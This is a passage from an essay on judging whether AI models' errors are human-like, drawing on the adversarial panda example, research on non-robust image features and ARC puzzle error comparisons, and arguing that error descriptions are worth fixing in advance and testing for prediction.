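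However, an explanation can sometimes give us real understanding of an error that made no sense before. Someone who learns that Capgras patients lack the usual emotional response to familiar faces has learned something true about them, and can use it to predict, for instance, that a patient might accept his wife on the telephone, where he can't see her face. The explanation of the kiwi error is similarly useful if we can use it to predict which other irrelevant clauses will mislead the model. If an explanation only makes a single past error feel natural, it gives us no reason to think we have understood the error.

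For the same reason, judges should read a new problem and write down the wrong answers they would expect from a person before they see the model's answer. This would be stricter than the imaginability criterion is meant to be, since people often fail to predict human errors too. We could allow for that by having the same judges predict the errors of people they haven't met and comparing the two scores.

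### How specific the description is

Even without hindsight, the same error can be human-like under one description and alien under another. In a 2014 example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. A network that had recognised the panda then classified the altered photograph as a gibbon, with more than 99% confidence.

The network mistook one furry animal for another, as a child at a zoo might, but its answer changed because of noise that people can't see, which would not change a child's answer.

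Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made a third description possible in 2019. They altered pictures so that a network would misclassify them, for example so that it classified a dog as a cat, and labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. They then trained a new network on the relabelled pictures. Although the labels looked wrong to people, the new network recognised ordinary photographs of cats much better than chance.

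The faint patterns therefore carry information about what is in a photograph. So we could also say that Goodfellow's network relied on a clue that is usually reliable, as Paul did at the party when he took water in a martini glass for a martini. The same error can be classed as human-like or alien, depending on whether we mention that people can't see the clue.

The ARC results change in a similar way as we describe them more precisely:

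- People and models both use rules that are too simple.
- They both often rely on the wrong feature of a puzzle.
- They differ somewhat in the details. For example, the faulty programs behind models' errors contain extra arithmetic in 10% to 16% of cases, compared with about 5% for people. People are more likely to leave out a single step of drawing or colouring.
- They differ a lot in which puzzles they fail.

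Someone could cite the top of this list to show that models are like us, or the bottom to show that they are alien, without saying anything false. But two people would also look less alike further down the list, so a difference between a model and a person means little until we know how much people differ from one another at the same level of detail. The vision studies usually make this comparison, but people who argue from a single strange answer almost never do.

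Always choosing the most general description of an error, or always the most detailed, doesn't solve the problem either. "It left out a step" fits both a tired accountant and a calculator with a broken carry circuit. If we describe errors in terms of individual neurons or attention heads, no person's errors will match a model's, or even another person's.

A better approach is to choose the description before comparing the systems, and to require that it predict new errors. We can predict what someone will do on the next grid from "it colours the rightmost shape red", but hardly at all from "it took a shortcut". We could set new grids in which the rightmost shape isn't the odd one out, and see whether the people and models who made this error make it again. If they do, they are alike in a fairly specific way. If the people switch to the correct rule while the models keep colouring the rightmost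 shape, the original match was less informative than it looked.
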